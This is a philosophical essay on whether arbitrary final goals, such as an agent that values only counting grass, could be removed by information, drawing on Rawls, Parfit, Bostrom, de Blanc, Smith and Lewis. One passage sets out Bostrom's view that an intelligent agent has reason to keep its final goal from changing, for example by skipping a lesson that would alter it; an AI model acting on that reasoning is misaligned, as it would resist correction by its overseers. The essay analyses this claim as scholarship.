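The agent isn't protecting its goal by staying ignorant, either. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, points out that in formal models of this kind, information never has negative value. If the agent had telephoned the groundsman before leaving, it could have gone east when the grass was long and west when it wasn't, for an expected 0.9 × 8,000 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 7,700 blades. The call would have been worth 300 blades. A history of lawnmowers that couldn't affect any of its decisions would be worth nothing. (Bostrom adds that these models make assumptions that often fail in real life, such as that nobody values knowledge for its own sake.)

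In the example, the agent's valuation stays fixed only by assumption. We could just as easily describe an agent whose utility for grass halves every time it pictures its sister's face. The example also doesn't show that people are like the original agent, and it is doubtful that anyone has a tidy utility function.

The example does show that there is no contradiction in being excellent at forecasting and planning while having a pointless goal. A programmer could write a crude version of this agent today, and could improve its forecasts about lawns without changing the numbers it assigns to outcomes. That makes the second premise of the psychological argument very plausible. It doesn't support the normative argument, because a critic could say that the agent has no reason to want what it plans for so well.

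### Two kinds of grass counter

The original grass counter is a more complicated character. Rawls (1999) introduces him in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* while discussing what he calls the Aristotelian Principle, that people generally enjoy using their trained abilities, and enjoy it more when the activity is more complex. This is supposed to explain why people who can play both chess and draughts tend to prefer chess. The grass counter is an exception, because he is clever enough to earn a living by solving difficult mathematical problems but enjoys only counting grass.

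Rawls says we would first try other explanations, such as that the man acquired an aversion to company early in life and counts grass to avoid people. In that case counting is a means, and facts could easily undermine it. He might learn that night watchmen meet even fewer people, or that the people he avoids are kinder than he thinks. But if it is his nature to enjoy counting and nothing else, and there is no feasible way to change him, Rawls accepts that a rational plan for him will centre on counting and that counting is good for him.

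Even this version isn't a perfect example of an arbitrary final goal, because the man enjoys counting. If he counts for the sake of enjoyment, learning that he would enjoy the violin more could lead him to stop, so Rawls has to stipulate that he wouldn't enjoy it. A better test would be a man who wants to count grass whether or not he enjoys it, since no fact about how much he would enjoy the violin would show that he had made a mistake.

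Bruckner (2016), in *Quirky Desires and Well-Being*, complains that critics of desire theories use the grass counter as an obvious example of a worthless desire, although Rawls introduced him to argue that counting *was* good for him. On Bruckner's view, satisfying a desire benefits a person if and only if she could, when asked, describe its object in a way that lets other people see what she sees in it. Someone who wants to watch the sunset could mention the colours. The grass counter could say that counting is as soothing as a walk on the beach, or that the blades all look alike until he counts them and notices their differences. The description must also be true, so a man who wants powdered rhino horn because he thinks it cures sexual dysfunction doesn't meet the condition, since the horn has no such effect.

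Bruckner doubts that full information would remove such desires. Philosophers who find the grass counter troubling imagine that he values something worthless, not that he has overlooked a fact or reasoned badly. Bruckner argues that more facts won't stop the grass counter, because ignorance isn't what keeps him counting.

This is too quick, because what sustains a desire may differ from what could end it. Bruckner himself discusses someone who enjoys eating bull testicles only as long as he doesn't think about what they are. So his argument shows that full information *needn't* remove a quirky desire, but he has no grounds for the stronger claim that it won't.

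He is right, though, that full-information tests can't distinguish between two men who both go on counting. One can explain that the blades are beautiful, which gives him a further reason for counting that other people can see the point of, so his goal isn't arbitrary. The other can say only that he wants to count. Bruckner thinks that satisfying this second man's desire does him no good, but if the desire survives the facts, it passes the test, as the first man's does. Mariqueo-Russell would accept both desires anyway, since he thinks fulfilling a pointless desire can still benefit the person who has it.

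### Pain on a Tuesday

Parfit's best-known example of an arbitrary preference is harder to accept than a liking for lawns. In a passage that Bostrom quotes from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines a hedonist who cares equally about all his future experiences, except that he never cares about pains or pleasures on a future Tuesday. On a Tuesday, he cares in the normal way about what is happening to him. But on any other day, he would choose great suffering on the following Tuesday over the mildest pain on a Wednesday.

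The man doesn't believe that pain hurts less on Tuesdays. He knows on Monday that Tuesday's operation will be agony and that he will spend the day wishing he had chosen differently. So he has made no factual mistake that full information could correct, yet Parfit thinks his preference is irrational, and most people agree. If they are right, the first premise of the normative argument looks false, because the fact that the operation will be agony is a reason against the man's preference but doesn't contradict any of his beliefs.

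A defender of the premise could look for another fault in him, such as preferences that conflict over time. Suppose his operation is booked for Wednesday, when the hospital has an anaesthetist and it will hardly hurt. On Monday he pays £10 to move it to Tuesday, when there is no anaesthetist. On Tuesday morning he pays another £10 to move it back. He has lost £20 and has the appointment he started with.

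In *John Danaher on The Superintelligent Will*, a discussion on LessWrong, a commenter adds that the man would have trouble curing himself, because on other days he sees no benefit in coming to care about Tuesdays, and on a Tuesday it is too late. The commenter attributes this to the man's utility not being constant, unlike the grass-counting agent's.

Information would help him avoid wasting the £20. If he foresees on Monday that he will change his mind, he can keep his money or book a Tuesday appointment that he can't move. This would make him a better planner, but he would still be indifferent to Tuesday's pain when he booked.

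Sharon Street defended a character of this kind in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post, she distinguishes two versions of him. In the first, his preferences change at midnight, so his Monday self plots against his Tuesday self almost as if they were different people. In the second, whom Street calls Indy, he is indifferent to Tuesday's pain on Tuesdays as well. She imagines that Indy's psychology runs in cycles, and that on Tuesdays he feels detached from pain, like a monk walking over hot coals, so he doesn't suffer from it in the ordinary way. Once we imagine him in detail, his booking operations for Tuesdays no longer seems so irrational.

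The post objects that Street has changed the example. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that he had stopped minding pain and infer that it was Tuesday. His indifference depends on his detachment, not on the day of the week. To separate the two, the post imagines him choosing between intense suffering on a Tuesday and moderate suffering on a Wednesday. If he chooses Tuesday, the experimenters will make him believe it is Wednesday, so he can't detach himself and the pain will feel just as bad as on any other day. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he was never really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses the intense suffering, he seems as irrational as Parfit's man.

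This seems a fair objection. Street makes Indy's preference reasonable by giving it a point, so it is no longer arbitrary. The real test is the man who knows all about the experiment and still chooses the Tuesday. The normative argument implies that no non-evaluative fact makes his choice irrational, and someone who can't accept this should give up the argument's first premise. The psychological argument is unaffected, because we can describe a man who makes this choice knowing every fact.

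### Whether anyone could have such a goal

Perhaps we can describe these people only because we haven't imagined them properly. Bruckner reports Street's view that philosophers who use such eccentrics in arguments must imagine them "in full and accurate depth". Street thinks that once we do, either the eccentric turns out to have reasons for what he wants, or we can't conceive of him at all. And if people can want only what strikes them as good in some respect, a man who sees nothing good in counting grass doesn't want to count it, even if he keeps counting it.

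This objection has some force against a bare stipulation that somebody wants a saucer of mud and has nothing more to say about it. But people can easily mistake a lack of sympathy for a lack of understanding. Bruckner borrows Anscombe's example of a Nazi who, trapped and about to die, wants to spend his last hour killing Jews because he thinks this befits a Nazi. Readers find the aim loathsome but have no trouble understanding what he sees in it.

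Unlike the Nazi, the grass-counting agent can't explain itself, so we could concede that it has no desire to count grass, only a stable tendency to choose whatever leads to more counting. It would still collect information, change its plans and reach the right lawn. Bostrom makes a similar allowance for systems so alien that nothing in them clearly corresponds to beliefs and desires. The psychological argument can then be about goals in this thinner sense. The normative argument becomes somewhat less interesting, because if the agent has only a tendency, calling its goal rational may make no more sense than calling it irrational.

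Suppose instead that the agent has a real desire, and that the desire involves seeing counting as good. Its goal then rests on something like an evaluative belief, which would make the normative argument's second premise false as it stands. But facts like the age of the universe or a sister's illness don't contradict that belief by themselves. Someone would have to show that counting isn't good, and it is a further question whether any evaluative facts could show this.

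Our failure to imagine an agent isn't strong evidence that it couldn't exist. Bostrom remarks that Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different to us only because we are used to comparing human beings with one another, and that they would look very similar among all possible minds.

### Goals whose objects don't exist

The grass counter's goal concerns something that exists. Agnes, a church organist, wants above all to please God. She isn't hoping for a reward, and would want to please him even if he never found out who had been playing. Suppose there is no God and Agnes comes to know this.

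LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives a believer's loss of faith as a clear human example of how an agent's goals may stop making sense when its model of reality changes. The facts seem to have refuted Agnes's goal, and Hume would probably agree, since her desire rests on a false supposition. If so, the second premise of the normative argument should be amended to say that some final goals don't rest on any *false* belief, because most final goals presuppose that their objects exist or could exist. Even the grass counter presupposes that there is grass.

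It would be better to say that the facts have emptied Agnes's goal than that they have refuted it. They have refuted her belief that there is a God, but she may still think that if there were one, pleasing him would be the best thing she could do. Suppose every outcome in which she pleases God has a utility of 1 and every other outcome has a utility of 0. Once she is certain that there is no God, every plan has an expected utility of 0. Her valuation is the same as before, but it no longer ranks any plan above another.

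This requires complete certainty. If she gives God even a one in a million chance of existing, and playing the organ would please him if he did, then playing has an expected utility of 0.000001 and staying in bed has an expected utility of zero. With no other desires, she would still go to church every Sunday. In practice she also likes sleeping late, and that desire would soon outweigh a goal with so little chance of success.

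Agnes might also reinterpret her goal. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc 2011) examines how an artificial agent could do this. De Blanc uses "ontology" to mean the model of the world an agent uses to predict and evaluate the results of its actions. Suppose an agent aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects, it may not be obvious which states of the world count as success. The goal still has content, since there are still warm rooms and cold ones, but it is ill-defined until the agent has some way of translating it into the new model.

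De Blanc's method searches for a pair of maps, one from the new model to the old and one back, that make each model match the other as closely as possible, both in how actions change the state of the world and in what the agent would observe. The agent then gives each state in the new model the value of the corresponding old state, or a weighted average of the values if several old states correspond.

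He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. A computer search from random starting points found several possible pairs of maps, and the best of ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one. The new right-hand end therefore got a utility of 1 and every other location got 0, which is what most people would expect.

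The map split the new middle location about evenly between the two old locations in the middle of the corridor. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second location from the left, the same map would have given the new second location a utility of 1 and the new middle one a utility of about 0.5. The agent couldn't have found this sensible compromise by measuring the corridor more carefully, because it depends on a rule for carrying old values over to a new model. De Blanc calls his rule ad hoc, and it works only for a limited class of models and isn't practical for large ones.

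The rule would be much less convincing for Agnes. It requires every state in the new model to correspond to some state or mixture of states in the old one, even if nothing matches well. Suppose she used to take a feeling of calm after the last hymn as a sign that God was pleased. The closest match for "God is pleased" might then be any Sunday on which she feels calm, and she would come to value those Sundays. She could reasonably object that she had wanted to please God, not to feel calm. She might instead start helping her neighbours, because she had thought God wanted that sort of thing, or she might decide that nothing can replace pleasing God.

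All three responses fit the facts equally well. The right one, if there is one, depends on what Agnes cared about, and she may never have had to settle that while she believed in God.

The goal of saving souls may be easier to reinterpret. A missionary who learns that there are no immaterial souls might conclude that he was always trying to help people become less cruel and less afraid of dying, and carry on much as before. But if he wanted only to get an immortal substance into heaven, his goal is as empty as Agnes's.

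An agent could avoid such crises by valuing only its own perceptions, since these don't disappear when it changes its theory of the world. This wouldn't have satisfied Agnes, and De Blanc finds it unsatisfactory for artificial agents because their makers usually care about changes in the world rather than the signals a machine receives.

### Bostrom on intelligence and final goals

Bostrom uses Hume and Parfit to defend the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. One of his examples is an artificial intelligence that cares only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. If beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire, as Hume held, then acquiring beliefs about what is good wouldn't by itself change what a highly intelligent agent wanted. But Bostrom doesn't depend on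 Hume's view. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, a strong enough standing desire might override them, or a very intelligent agent might never acquire them.

Bostrom uses Parfit's example of a man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays to separate intelligence from rationality. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He says Parfit may be right that the man is irrational, but the man could still be extremely intelligent. The example isn't ideal, since a man whose preferences reverse every Tuesday has trouble carrying out a long plan, but a man who was indifferent to Tuesday's pain on every day of the week would avoid that problem. So Bostrom needs something like the psychological argument but not the normative one. His claim is also about which agents are possible, not which ones anybody is likely to build.

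Bostrom adds that an intelligent agent usually has a reason to prevent its final goal from changing, because it is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal later. It will often change its subgoals when it learns something, as the grass-counting agent did when it changed lawns. But if that agent knew that a botany lesson would somehow make it lose interest in grass, it would have a reason to skip the lesson. Bostrom allows for exceptions. For example, an agent might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it, or restate an old goal to fit a new ontology.

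Gillis argues in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* that the need to restate goals creates a problem for the orthogonality thesis. A mind capable of pioneering science must be able to replace its model of the world, and Gillis thinks it would therefore have to be open to changes in its values. This would largely rule out an extremely capable machine that went on caring only about paperclips. But a mind can be open to restating its goal without being open to every new goal. De Blanc's agent, for example, replaces its model of the corridor and still heads for the right-hand end. Gillis's argument is more persuasive when a discovery leaves nothing that closely matches the old goal, as happened to Agnes. A revolution in physics might change what the grass-counting agent believes grass is made of, but the agent could probably still tell one blade from the next.

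## Whether evaluative facts or facts about a desire's origin could remove it

Suppose the grass-counter knows everything about lawns and about what else he could do with his life, and still wants to count. Some philosophers would say he hasn't yet learned the most important fact, that counting grass isn't worth doing. Others might tell him where his desire came from, hoping he would trust it less.

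### Adding verdicts to the list of facts

Derek Parfit and Thomas Nagel believe that there are truths about what people have reason to want, and that these truths don't depend on what anyone actually wants. Nagel's starting point in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) is that a severe headache strikes him as bad, not merely as something he dislikes. He sees no good argument for treating this impression as an illusion. If there are such truths, someone who doesn't know them isn't fully informed, so a full-information test should include them.

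Brandt left out evaluative facts because a test that was supposed to define "good" couldn't start from verdicts about what is good. Including them changes what a desire's survival shows. Suppose counting grass really is a waste of a life, and a man who counts it accepts this but still wants to go on. Under Brandt's test, his desire was rational because it survived. Now its survival can't count in its favour, because we already know that the goal is a poor one. It shows only that he doesn't respond to a truth about value, which is also what Parfit thinks is wrong with the man who doesn't care about pain on Tuesdays.

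It would also be harder to carry out. An astronomer can tell him the age of the universe, but thoughtful people disagree about which lives are worthwhile. If he takes a philosopher's word for it, he may only be adopting the philosopher's tastes, which Brandt's ban on evaluative language was meant to prevent.

Even if he believed the verdict, would it affect what he wants? In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Nagel argues that a desire can result from recognising a reason. Suppose a woman who isn't hungry now buys a sandwich because she will be hungry on tomorrow's train. She presumably wants to avoid being hungry tomorrow, and on Nagel's view she may want this simply because she sees that she will have a reason to eat, even if she didn't want it before. If Nagel is right, the grass-counter might stop wanting to count because he sees that it is pointless.

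Sinhababu, in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, holds instead that reasoning can change a desire only if one of its premises is a desire. The woman would then need a standing wish not to go hungry, and the grass-counter would need something like a wish not to waste his life. Most people do have such a wish, so both philosophers can explain why such a verdict sometimes changes somebody's plans. They disagree about someone who has no such wish, like the imaginary agent that values nothing but grass. On Sinhababu's principle, that agent couldn't reason from "this is pointless" to wanting something else.

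### What a fully rational self would want

Michael Smith has tried to connect beliefs about value with desires while keeping most of Hume's psychology. In his 1989 symposium with Lewis, he begins with three claims that are each plausible but hard to combine: moral judgements express beliefs, there is some necessary connection between making such a judgement and having a motive to act on it, and motives consist partly of desires. If beliefs and desires are as separate as Hume thought, it is hard to see how a belief could be necessarily connected to a motive.

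Smith's solution in *The Moral Problem* (1994) is that the connection holds only insofar as a person is rational. He thinks that believing you have a reason to do something means believing you would want yourself to do it if you were fully rational, which includes having no false beliefs and having deliberated well. If you believe this and still have no desire to do it, you are irrational by your own standards. A Humean can agree with this, and Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, quote Smith's remark that Humeans needn't deny that rationality requires certain beliefs and desires to go together.

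If the grass-counter is rational and comes to believe that his fully rational self would want him to stop counting, he will want to stop. This gives him a new desire but doesn't remove the old one, so he might stop counting and miss it. Smith allows that depression or weakness of will could also prevent him from forming the new desire.

The belief must also be true to be on the list of facts, and its truth depends on what fully rational people would want. Smith thinks that good deliberation makes a person's desires more coherent and unified, and that all fully rational people would want the same things for the same circumstances. As evidence, he points out that moral argument has brought people to agree about matters such as slavery. He accepts that if fully rational people wouldn't converge, there would be no reasons of the kind he describes.

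In *Do the Desires of Rational Agents Converge?* (1999), Sobel doubts that Smith has given adequate grounds to expect this. The doubt seems justified, at least for arbitrary goals. The people who came to agree about slavery already had a great deal in common, including a capacity for sympathy. Coherence also requires little of someone who wants only one thing. A man who loves his friends, plays the cello and counts grass might find that the counting fits badly with the rest of his life. But an agent that cares only about grass already has a unified set of desires, so coherence doesn't require it to drop any.

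### Lewis on desire as belief

One could propose a closer link: that a rational person wants something exactly as much as she is confident that it would be good. Lewis called this "Desire as Belief" and argued, in papers of 1988 and 1996, that it conflicts with the standard way of revising beliefs given new evidence. For simplicity, he treated goodness as all or nothing.

Suppose Ruth has applied to veterinary college. She thinks there is an even chance that she will get in and an even chance that getting in would be good. She treats the two as independent, so she gives each of the four combinations a probability of one quarter.

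A friend who knows the college well has seen Ruth's decision letter. The friend won't reveal the decision, but truthfully tells her that she hasn't had a lucky escape. This rules out the combination in which the college has rejected her and she is better off not going. On the standard rule, Ruth sets the probability of this combination to zero and scales up the others in proportion. Then she opens the letter and learns that she has been admitted.

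| Possibility | At first | After the remark | After the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| She gets in, and this is good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| She gets in, and this isn't good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| The college rejects her, but getting in would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| The college rejects her, and getting in wouldn't have been good | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| *Probability that getting in is good* | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

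If Ruth's desire to get in matches the bottom row, the remark strengthens it from 1/2 to 2/3, and the letter weakens it to 1/2 again. So she wants the place less as soon as she learns that she has it. Lewis thought that this couldn't be right. His argument, in the simpler form that Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, reconstruct, is roughly this:

1. A rational person always wants a thing exactly as much as she is confident that it is good.
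2. Merely learning that a thing is true doesn't change how much she wants it. (Bradley and List call this the invariance requirement.)
3. So learning that it is true can't change her confidence that it is good either.
4. But ordinary evidence, such as the friend's remark, can put her in a position where learning that it is true *would* change her confidence.
5. So if she revises her beliefs in the standard way, 1 and 2 can't both hold.

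Lewis gave up the first claim. In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Hájek and Pettit (2004) say that claiming only a rough match between desire and confidence wouldn't help, because evidence can make the two differ greatly. Still, even if the argument succeeded, it wouldn't show that evaluative beliefs never affect desires.

The second claim is easier to doubt than it looks. Ruth took the friend's remark as a good sign about the college. Once she knows she is in, the remark is no longer evidence about whether that is good, since it would have been true either way. It is sensible for her confidence to fall back to one half, and her desire should fall too if it depends on that confidence. Bradley and List argue more generally that we have no reason to insist on invariance when learning that something is true bears on whether it is good, and there is no conflict when it doesn't.

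Stefánsson and Bradley add that invariance is inconsistent with the decision theory Lewis was using. In that theory, the strength of a desire is usually understood as how welcome the news that it is satisfied would be, and news is no longer welcome once one is certain of it. For example, once Ruth has the letter telling her she is in, she can no longer look forward to hearing it.

Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, changes the first claim instead. On his version, Ruth's desire matches the probability that getting in is good *given that she gets in*. This is one half in all three columns, so nothing she learns here makes her want the place less. Douglas Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, reports Lewis's answer that Price's version is really a different theory. On that theory, there is one objective good, and rational agents who start with the same beliefs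 and have the same evidence must all want it to the same degree. Lewis didn't try to refute this theory, but he thought it wasn't the view he had been asked to consider. Campbell replies that "good" could pick out different things for different agents, so Price needn't accept that his version is the theory Lewis described. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, argues that the theory Lewis described also faces problems when combined with three further conditions.

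Hájek and Pettit use the same flexibility in "good" more directly. Suppose that when Ruth calls something good, she means roughly that she approves of it. Her words may then express a different proposition as her state of mind changes, so Lewis's proof, which follows a single proposition throughout, doesn't apply. Lewis had seen this escape and thought it too easy to celebrate, but Hájek and Pettit answer that it still works. It doesn't help a realist like Parfit much, though. If "counting is good" means that the grass-counter approves of counting, the sentence is true when he says it, and learning this won't turn him against counting. Hájek and Pettit also suggest, more promisingly, that "right" could mean whatever does most good *as far as the agent can tell*. The meaning would still vary with her beliefs, but what is good needn't depend on anyone's approval.

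In their own solution, Bradley and List describe an agent who treats questions of fact and questions of value as independent, as Ruth did at first. Such an agent can satisfy both of Lewis's claims as long as she learns only non-evaluative facts. Those facts can change her plans, but not her views about value or how much she wants any fully described outcome. So in a full-information test, someone whose desires follow her evaluative beliefs perfectly could learn all the facts on Brandt's list and keep every final goal, much as Hume would have predicted for goals that rest on no belief.

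A non-evaluative fact would have to be evidence about value to change her desire to count grass. For example, if everyone who had spent a lifetime counting grass came to regret it, she might take that as a sign that counting isn't worthwhile, or she might think it is only a fact about the other counters.

### Whether wanting something already presents it as good

The arguments so far treat evaluative belief and desire as separate states and concern whether one follows the other. On an older view, a desire itself presents its object as good. In *The Guise of the Good*, Tenenbaum finds versions of this view in Plato and reports that Kant called it an "old formula of the schools".

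The view helps explain why some answers make sense of what people do and others don't. In Tenenbaum's example, someone pumping water says she wants it to go a mile further south, and we would naturally ask why. If she says that some children would otherwise have no clean water, we needn't ask again, because we can see the good in it. Tenenbaum also compares desire with belief. To believe something is to take it to be true, and a false belief is a mistake even if the believer has reasoned well. If wanting something similarly involves taking it to be good, and is nothing more than that, the grass-counter's desire could be a mistake even though he has no false beliefs about the lawns.

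Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, objects that a young child wants things long before it has the concept of being worth wanting. Adults have to teach it that concept, and they could hardly do so without disciplining desires it already has. A defender can reply that the child regards a biscuit it wants as good without judging that the biscuit is good, just as people regard what they believe as true without having a further belief about truth.

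Velleman accepts that belief and desire differ in this way but denies that the difference involves a value judgement. A belief treats something as already so, and a desire treats it as something to bring about. This seems right, since an order for soup implies nothing about whether the soup is good. Velleman wants a theory that leaves room for agents who are "disaffected, refractory, silly, satanic, or punk". Grzankowski mentions Augustine, who wanted to steal pears he was only going to throw away and thought stealing them was a sin.

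Tenenbaum describes a standard reply to cases like this. Gary Watson imagines a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, though he sees nothing good in doing so. The reply is that hitting his opponent *appears* good to the player, but he doesn't believe the appearance. This reply rescues the view but makes it less useful to someone who hopes that evaluative facts would remove a desire, because an appearance can remain after a person has stopped believing it. For the facts to remove the grass-counter's desire, wanting to count would have to be more like a belief that counting is good, and the belief version of the view has the most trouble accounting for children's desires.

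A philosopher who expects evaluative facts to remove an arbitrary final goal must therefore hold that such facts exist, that the agent could come to believe them, and that this agent's desires would follow its beliefs. Hume denies that the last claim is true of agents in general. Parfit doesn't need that claim, because if the man accepts that counting is worthless and still wants to count, Parfit can call him irrational.

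### Hypnosis

Walter is sure that a badger lives under the town hall. Then he learns that a hypnotist gave him this belief. Unless he has other evidence, he should stop believing it, because the hypnotist would have given him the belief whether or not there was a badger.

Suppose the hypnotist also gave Walter a taste for pickled walnuts. Walter learns this, eats another walnut and enjoys it as much as the last one. He had claimed only that he liked pickled walnuts, not that they were an especially fine food. The discovery has removed the support for his belief about the badger, but his liking for walnuts didn't need support of that kind.

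A final goal is more complicated, because people usually have opinions about their goals. Suppose the hypnotist made Walter want above all to build a model of the town hall out of matchsticks, and also convinced him that this is an excellent way to spend a life. Learning where the conviction came from should make him less confident of it, but not confident that the model is worthless, since the hypnotist may have chosen something worthwhile by luck. Lewis attacked the thesis that desire matches this kind of confidence. If the thesis were true and Walter's confidence dropped from 90% to 50%, he would want to build the model a little more than half as much as before. On Hume's view, he could lose the conviction entirely and still want to build it just as much.

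Many people would in fact recoil from a desire that they knew a hypnotist had given them. They might hate the thought of somebody else running their lives, or suspect that the hypnotist owned a match factory. In the first case, the fact has brought another of their desires into play. In the second, it gives them a reason to look more carefully at what the desire is making them do. Neither reaction shows that building the model is pointless. (Nor did Brandt call a desire irrational merely because a person had picked it up from her culture.)

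### Sour grapes

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discusses preferences that people form because they can't have something else. The fox in the fable can't reach the grapes, so he says they are sour. If nothing else has changed, he has a convenient false belief, and tasting one fallen grape would correct it. Elster is more interested in a fox who stops *wanting* grapes, sweet or sour. He calls this adaptive preference formation, and he thinks it happens without the fox's noticing, as a way of relieving frustration. It differs from deliberately trying to be content with what one can get.

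Leonard, a viola player, auditions for an orchestra three times. Within a fortnight of the third rejection, he finds that he would rather play at weddings. Years later, he rereads his diary and realises that he had learned nothing about orchestras or weddings in that fortnight. He has been telling his friends that orchestral players are joyless, and he now has good reason to doubt it. But he may well look forward to playing at Saturday's wedding as much as ever.

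Leonard learned from the diary how his preference began, but an offer of a place in the orchestra would show what was sustaining it. Elster suggests that if a person is free to have the thing he claims not to want, the lack of it can't explain his preference. If Leonard still prefers weddings after the offer, his preference no longer depends on the rejection, whatever started it. If he accepts at once, his preference depended on his belief that the orchestra was out of reach, and the news of a vacancy has removed that preference.

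Elster raised the problem mainly against utilitarians, who might conclude that the fox loses nothing by being unable to reach grapes he no longer wants. That is a serious objection to using people's preferences to measure how well off they are, but it doesn't show that the fox would want the grapes again if he knew why he had stopped.

### Desires with an evolutionary explanation

Natural selection probably explains much of why parents want their children to flourish, since people who didn't care for their children left fewer descendants. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Sharon Street uses such explanations against realists like Parfit. She argues that, if some truths about value hold whatever anyone wants, only a remarkable coincidence would make the attitudes that helped our ancestors reproduce match them. A realist could say that our ancestors survived because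 they detected these truths, but Street thinks this explanation is poor science.

Street concludes that we should give up realism, not that we should stop caring about our children. If our attitudes make things valuable, there was no independent truth about value for our evolved attitudes to get wrong. Enoch replies on behalf of realists that survival may really be good, in which case selection would have pushed us towards some true beliefs about value even if our ancestors never detected those truths. Whoever is right, the evolutionary explanation threatens a realist's confidence much more than a subjectivist's, and a parent from either camp can read Street and still care about their children.

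An argument that a desire's origin should remove it has to assume more than that the origin was disreputable:

1. Wanting the thing involves taking it to be good.
2. The origin of the desire had no connection with whether the thing is good.
3. The person has no other grounds for thinking that it is good.
4. A rational person who loses her grounds for taking something to be good stops wanting it.

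Hume would reject the first claim and the last. A subjectivist can reject the second, because on her view the hypnotist-induced desire may be what makes its object good for the person who has it. A realist can accept all four for a goal that a hypnotist picked at random, and still reject the second for parental love. Walter may not need to settle any of this. If he has spent eleven years on the model and has watched schoolchildren crowd round it looking for their own houses near the town hall, he can reject the third.
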